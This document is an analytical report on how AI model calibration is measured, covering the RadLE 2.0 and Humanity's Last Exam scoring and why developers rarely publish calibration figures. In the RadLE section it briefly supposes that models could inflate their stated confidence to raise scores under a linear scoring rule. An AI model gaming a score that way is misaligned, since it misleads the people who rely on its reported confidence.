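A low hallucination rate doesn't even show that a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Its index would be −20 and its hallucination rate 100%. If it abstained on half the questions at random, it would be expected to give 20 right and 30 wrong answers, which would raise its index to −10 and cut its rate to 37.5%. If it instead abstained on 50 questions that it would have got wrong, its index would be 30 and its rate 17%. Abstaining at random therefore raises the index, though much less than abstaining on questions the model would get wrong.

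Abstention is still worth measuring. Kalai and colleagues point out that some people ignore warnings of low confidence, and that for these people it may be better if the model withholds a doubtful answer.

### RadLE 2.0

RadLE (Radiology's Last Exam) tests whether AI models can diagnose difficult cases from medical images. The first version scored only accuracy. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3 Pro, used through the ordinary chat interface, got 51% of the 50 cases right, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

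The same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, expanded the test to 200 cases and 16 models in 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the new scoring. Models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A right answer at high confidence earns the full 10 points, a wrong answer at the same confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points.

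A panel of radiologists had a confidence-weighted score of 988.7, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, nearly equal to the radiologists', but its confidence-weighted score was at least 230 points below theirs.

A different model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, came first on a third measure, which tests whether a system refers the right cases to a radiologist. Meta had recently cut this model's hallucination rate almost in half, mainly by making it decline to answer more often. By contrast, open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. The researchers calculated that several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more.

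If the middle of RadLE's confidence scale works the same way as the top, its scoring is another linear rule that rewards claiming certainty. A model whose diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right would expect 2 points if it staked all 10, but only 1 if it staked 5. This would matter if developers trained models on the scoring. It affects the current results less, as long as models don't adjust their reported confidence to raise their scores.

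With 200 cases, chance can also move a model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the radiologists and the best model is harder to attribute to chance, although the laboratory had not yet published its full analysis when The Decoder reported the scores.

### How counting confidence changes a ranking

Ranking models by calibration error alone can put less accurate models above more accurate ones. On the 2026 leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, o3 would move from 20th place to second, ahead of a model that answers more than twice as many questions correctly.

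The Brier score is a better choice because it is a proper scoring rule, but it has a related problem if it covers only a model's chosen answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used it this way in ConfidenceBench, with four-option questions and stated confidence. They compared models with a baseline that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence, which gives a score of

$$0.25 \times (0.25 - 1)^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

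Five of their 15 models did worse than this, which doesn't by itself show that they were inaccurate or badly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence would also do worse, with a score of 0.24, even though it is perfectly calibrated and far more accurate than guessing. Its Brier score is higher only because an event with a 60% chance is harder to predict than one with a 25% chance.

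ConfidenceBench sensibly counts each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a model can't improve its score by refusing hard questions to have them excluded.

Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy solves the problem with the baseline. The difference is the reward used in RLCR, and it equals twice the average score over every possible confidence threshold. A random guesser whose stated confidence matches its accuracy gets 0.06, and the 60% model gets 0.36.

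The published figures for Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough version of this calculation. The Brier score is approximately the squared RMS error plus a remainder that depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The leaderboard doesn't give enough information to calculate the remainder, but if it is the same for every model, accuracy minus the squared RMS error ranks the models. The table shows the leaderboard's top two models and six models that Codesota identifies by their accuracy.

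| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Accuracy minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 54.8% | 39% | 0.40 |
| Second entry | 46.5% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 0.30 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 57% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 42% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 0.14 |

The second entry narrowly overtakes the first, so a modest difference in the remainder could restore the original order. The larger changes are more secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second entry are almost tied on accuracy, but one scores less than half as much as the other when the score includes confidence. Gemini 3 Pro, which led RadLE 2.0 on accuracy but lost that lead when confidence was included, drops from sixth place in this table to last.

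Large differences in accuracy still matter most. By the same calculation, o3 scores only 0.09, despite having one of the lowest calibration errors on the leaderboard. Counting confidence mainly changes the order of models with similar accuracy, which are the ones a buyer choosing between leading products is most likely to compare.

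## Why the loss was noticed late and seldom tracked

The delay before calibration was first measured was often shorter than it looks. Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of their own models in 2022 and 2023, but there is little sign that either did so regularly. Public calibration figures for recent language models mostly come from outside sources, such as the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam.

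### How long each loss went unmeasured

Twelve years passed between the 2005 study that found small networks well calibrated and the 2017 study that found deep ones overconfident. For most of that time there were no very deep networks to measure. Guo and colleagues point to features that had only recently become common: hundreds of layers, batch normalization (2015) and the weak weight decay of the best ImageNet models of 2015. The delay was about two years counting from these features, or five counting from AlexNet (2012). Minderer and colleagues later found AlexNet worse calibrated than the best models of 2021, so a test in 2012 might have found a problem.

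| Practice | What it optimised | When it spread | Early calibration test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deep image classifiers | Accuracy, when choosing between models | 2015–2016 | 2017 | Guo and colleagues, at Cornell University |
| Instruction tuning | Likeness to example responses | 2021–2022 | November 2023 | Outside researchers, on LLaMA-7B |
| RLHF for general assistants | Human preference | 2022 | July 2022 | Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic |
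| RLVR for reasoning models | Correct final answers | Late 2024 and 2025 | January 2025 | Phan and colleagues, for Humanity's Last Exam |

Earlier tests may exist, so the true delays could be shorter. In the last row, Phan and colleagues tested only finished reasoning models. Later in 2025, Damani and colleagues compared a model before and after RLVR.

Researchers needed access to a model to test its calibration. Guo and colleagues could train their own networks on public photographs. In 2022 the large RLHF models and their base models were mostly available only inside the companies that built them, so Anthropic had to test its own. Outsiders could more easily compare models before and after RLHF once developers released weights such as LLaMA's.

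RLHF is older than the table suggests. Researchers used it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and in 2019 and 2020 on language models that continued a text in a given style or wrote summaries. A game or a summary has no single right answer for a model to be confident about, so calibration in the sense used for exam questions did not obviously apply. Calibration became relevant when developers used RLHF on models that answer general questions.

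### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF to carry out users' requests. They measured how often people preferred its answers, how often it made things up, how toxic and biased its text was, and how well it did on several public tests. They did not measure calibration, although they already had most of what they needed on the multiple-choice tests, where they compared the model's log-probabilities for the options to pick each answer. They reported only accuracy on those tests.

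OpenAI also saw a warning sign when it trained one version of GPT-3 only on example responses, with 16 passes over the data. The model began to overfit after one pass, as measured by log loss on held-out examples, but longer training improved its scores from the reward model and from human raters, so the researchers continued. Guo and colleagues had seen something similar in the 110-layer ResNet, whose test error fell while its log loss rose.

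The closest Ouyang and colleagues came to measuring confidence was a test of social bias. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in, for example, whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and calculated the entropy of its choice between the two. Entropy here runs from 0 bits, when the model is certain of one sentence, to 1 bit, when it gives each 50%. These are the averages for the largest models, without any special instruction:

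| Training | Entropy, Winogender | Entropy, CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3) | 0.735 | 0.410 |
| Example responses only | 0.503 | 0.241 |
| RLHF | 0.618 | 0.326 |
| RLHF mixed with ordinary text (InstructGPT) | 0.737 | 0.413 |

Training on example responses made the model noticeably more certain. If it were equally certain about every CrowS-Pairs choice, the probability split between the two sentences would have gone from about 92–8 to 96–4. InstructGPT, whose training included log loss on ordinary text, was only as certain as GPT-3.

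This doesn't show that InstructGPT was calibrated, because the sentence pairs have no right answer. Nor does it show that RLHF makes models less certain than supervised training does, since the RLHF models started from a version that had made only two passes over the example responses. Still, the figures were some evidence that supervised training could change a model's certainty a good deal, more than a year before the LLaMA-7B experiments showed the same for calibration. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT did become more certain than GPT-3 (0.243 against 0.362 on CrowS-Pairs). Ouyang and colleagues noted the extra certainty but treated it as a finding about bias.

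InstructGPT's prose may also have hidden the problem, because anyone reading its hedged answers would have worried about too little confidence. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged too much partly because they had told their raters to reward humility.

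Anthropic measured calibration in April 2022, but mainly to find out whether it could trust its reward models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested whether their scores correctly predicted how often people would prefer one response to another. Reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

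A calibrated reward model does not guarantee a calibrated assistant, because training can still push the preferred answer's probability towards 100%. Kadavath and colleagues ran their quick test of RLHF models three months later.

### Nine model reports without a calibration result

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense published a review of the technical reports for nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They found results on dozens of ability and safety tests in every report, but no calibration results in any. They name the GPT-4 report, which had two calibration plots, as an earlier exception that later releases did not follow.

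The review is, by its own account, an illustration rather than a complete survey, and it may have missed isolated cases. Its sample of nine reports is also small. If 28% of all model reports included calibration, a random draw of nine would still contain none about 5% of the time. The nine reports come from only seven developers, since OpenAI and Google each have two. But the models are among the most widely used, so the omission matters even if some less prominent developer reports calibration.

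Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consulted the newest reports in May, so later reports can serve as a check on their findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, issued on September 1, is more than 200 pages long, but no heading in its table of contents mentions calibration. A calibration figure could still appear under another heading. In the summary, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. These results are more informative than accuracy alone, but abstention can change without any change in calibration.

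Searching such documents for the word "calibration" can mislead, because the word is also used in other senses. In the report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic credits the model with better "timing and calibration" in handling possibly harmful requests, which refers to how the model responds to them, not to whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

### The belief of 2005 and the cheap repair

Researchers may have been slow to notice the loss before 2017 because they trusted Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's finding that neural networks were calibrated. Guo and colleagues cite that study and describe their own result as a "great surprise". But the belief can't have been universal, since Hendrycks and Gimpel cite complaints about overconfident networks going back to 1998.

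It also can't explain why developers still left calibration out of their reports after researchers had come to expect poor calibration. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues cited ten papers reporting that modern networks were poorly calibrated. Two years later, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* called it surprising that RLHF did not make calibration much worse.

The success of temperature scaling may have made miscalibration look like a solved problem. Guo and colleagues presented the method as a simple recipe that fits one number and can use the same held-out data a developer already uses for tuning. Minderer and colleagues also say it is so simple that it can often be applied with almost no extra work. A developer might reasonably leave this step to whoever needs the probabilities.

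That reasoning has gaps. A temperature fitted on one kind of data may not suit another. Model families also still differ in calibration after temperature scaling, so a buyer would want to know the calibration figure even if everyone applied the repair. Chatbot users can't rescale a confidence that the model states in words. An easy repair may explain some of the neglect in image classification, where probabilities are readily available, but it is a weaker explanation for language models. None of these papers reports developers' own accounts of their reasons, so the explanation is inferred from what would have been reasonable.

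### Disputed measures and hidden probabilities

Cautious developers have some excuse for not reporting ECE, because its value depends on the bins and the sample size. Minderer and colleagues published their measurements in 28 variants, which shows how unsettled the choice of metric was. A company might not want to publish a number that a critic could change by choosing different bins.

But their main conclusions did not depend on the metric. A developer who distrusts bins could report the Brier score, which does not use them. Developers also publish other imperfect measures, such as win rates. These often depend on a language model as judge, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a miscalibrated judge can bias them. Disagreement over ECE is a reason to report a second measure alongside it rather than to leave calibration unreported.

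Hidden probabilities make calibration harder for outsiders to measure, which is probably one reason HELM's later leaderboards left it out. But the developers, who wrote the nine reports, have the probabilities. Six of the nine models (DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3) have downloadable weights, so anyone with enough computing power can read the probabilities directly. For the other three, a tester can still prompt the model to state its confidence.

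### Free text and a separate research community

A better excuse for not tracking calibration is that it has no agreed definition for long, open-ended answers. Measuring it requires a confidence and a judgment of correctness for each answer, and both are hard to define for a story or a business plan. Open-ended tasks like these are a large part of what people want from language models. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, while question answering and classification made up about 18%. A developer could fairly say that calibration on exam questions is little guide to most of the product.

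There is also more than one kind of confidence to report, and a single number would leave much of this out. For reasoning models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration checked throughout the chain of thought, because a confident early mistake can ruin the steps that follow.

But developers don't apply this excuse to accuracy. Most tests in the nine reports are multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or programming, where each answer is right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that existing calibration measures already work for these tests, and that reporting them would mean choosing a source of confidence and adding a column to a table.

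Even in machine translation, where the output is free text, researchers have long built systems that estimate a translation's quality without a reference translation. Such an estimate could serve as a confidence score, but papers rarely report it alongside the usual measure of translation quality. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the obstacle is "convention, not difficulty".

They also describe a divided research community. One group studies calibration and has good methods, while researchers outside it introduce models and benchmarks without using those methods. Published papers fit this pattern, but a lack of knowledge about calibration doesn't fully explain it. Anthropic (Kadavath and colleagues), OpenAI (the GPT-4 plots) and Google (Minderer and colleagues) had all published on calibration, yet their recent reports lack calibration results.

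Calling the omission a convention also partly restates what needs explaining. A convention this easy to break probably survives because few people gain by breaking it. Leaderboards that count only right answers give no credit for calibration, and the only developer to publish its calibration figure might draw attention to a weakness that its rivals could leave unmentioned. This motive is plausible but untested. Unlike the belief of 2005 and the hidden probabilities, it could explain why companies that have the probabilities, the answer keys and the expertise still seldom publish the figure.

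Failing to check calibration also hurts developers and researchers themselves. They use models to grade other models, write training data and pick out uncertain examples for people to label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a miscalibrated model can spoil all three, for example by passing its confident mistakes on to the next model. So having no use for calibrated confidence doesn't convincingly explain why they seldom tracked it either.

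### Weather forecasts and clinical risk scores

Weather forecasters have had the Brier score since 1950. Brier checked only 85 rain forecasts, so measuring calibration did not require large datasets or computers.

Medicine also uses predicted probabilities, such as a patient's risk of dying within five years, and a wrong one can lead to the wrong treatment. One might expect researchers to check these at least as carefully as rain forecasts. Six reviews suggest that they often don't:

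- *External validation of multivariable prediction models* looked at tests of existing models on new patients.
- *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* looked at clinical prediction models in general.
- *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* covered machine learning models for cancer.
- *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* covered mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders.
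- *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases* covered bowel cancer that has spread to the liver.
- *Using machine-learning risk prediction models to triage the acuity of undifferentiated patients* covered emergency care.

The table compares how often studies reported calibration with how often they reported discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, also called the C-statistic.

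| Models reviewed | Reported discrimination | Reported calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models, new patients | not given | 25 of 78 studies (32%) |
| Clinical models in general | 79% | 29% |
| Cancer, machine learning | 47 of 62 studies (76%) | 11 of 62 studies (18%) |
| Psychiatric treatment | 27 of 28 studies (96%) | 11 of 28 studies (39%) |
| Bowel cancer in the liver | 70 of 71 studies (99%) | 41 of 71 studies (58%) |
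| Emergency triage, machine learning | 81 models | 4 models |

Studies reported discrimination more often than calibration in all five reviews that give figures for both. In the psychiatric review, 16 studies reported only discrimination and none reported only calibration. The two reviews limited to machine learning have some of the lowest rates of calibration reporting, which may mean that the habits of machine learning research carried over into medicine. This comparison is weak, though, because the reviews cover different diseases and probably different years.

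Even the studies that checked calibration often did so poorly. In the review of tests on new patients, 15 studies used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed numbers of events across groups of patients, and only 11 showed a calibration plot. According to the oncology review, statisticians widely discourage the Hosmer–Lemeshow test because it doesn't show whether a model's predicted risks are too high or too low, or by how much.

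The history of medical prediction shows that researchers can neglect calibration even when the stakes are high and the model outputs a probability. Calibration is easier to track in weather forecasting because the outcome arrives within a day or so, and the organisation that issues the forecasts can keep comparing them with the weather. A clinical model may predict survival over three or five years, and the research team that publishes it may never see the patients on whom doctors later use it.

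AI developers are closer to the weather bureau in both respects. Exam questions come with answers, and developers run many of the same tests on one model after another. Slow feedback may help explain the neglect of calibration in medicine, but it can't explain why developers omit calibration on exam questions. The more important difference is probably that someone who reads "70% chance of rain" uses the probability itself, while someone who asks a chatbot a question mostly wants the answer. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a comparison of only three fields.

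If that is right, developers won't report calibration regularly until someone else requires it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score, and that reviewers treat a missing score as seriously as missing training settings. Medicine has a similar reporting guideline, TRIPOD. When *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* checked published models against it, only 14% came with information on both discrimination and calibration. The review doesn't compare papers from before and after the guideline, so it can't show whether TRIPOD helped.

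A leaderboard may have more effect than a guideline because its operator runs the test and doesn't rely on developers to volunteer results. Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam lists a calibration error for nearly every entry, while none of the nine model reports gives one.
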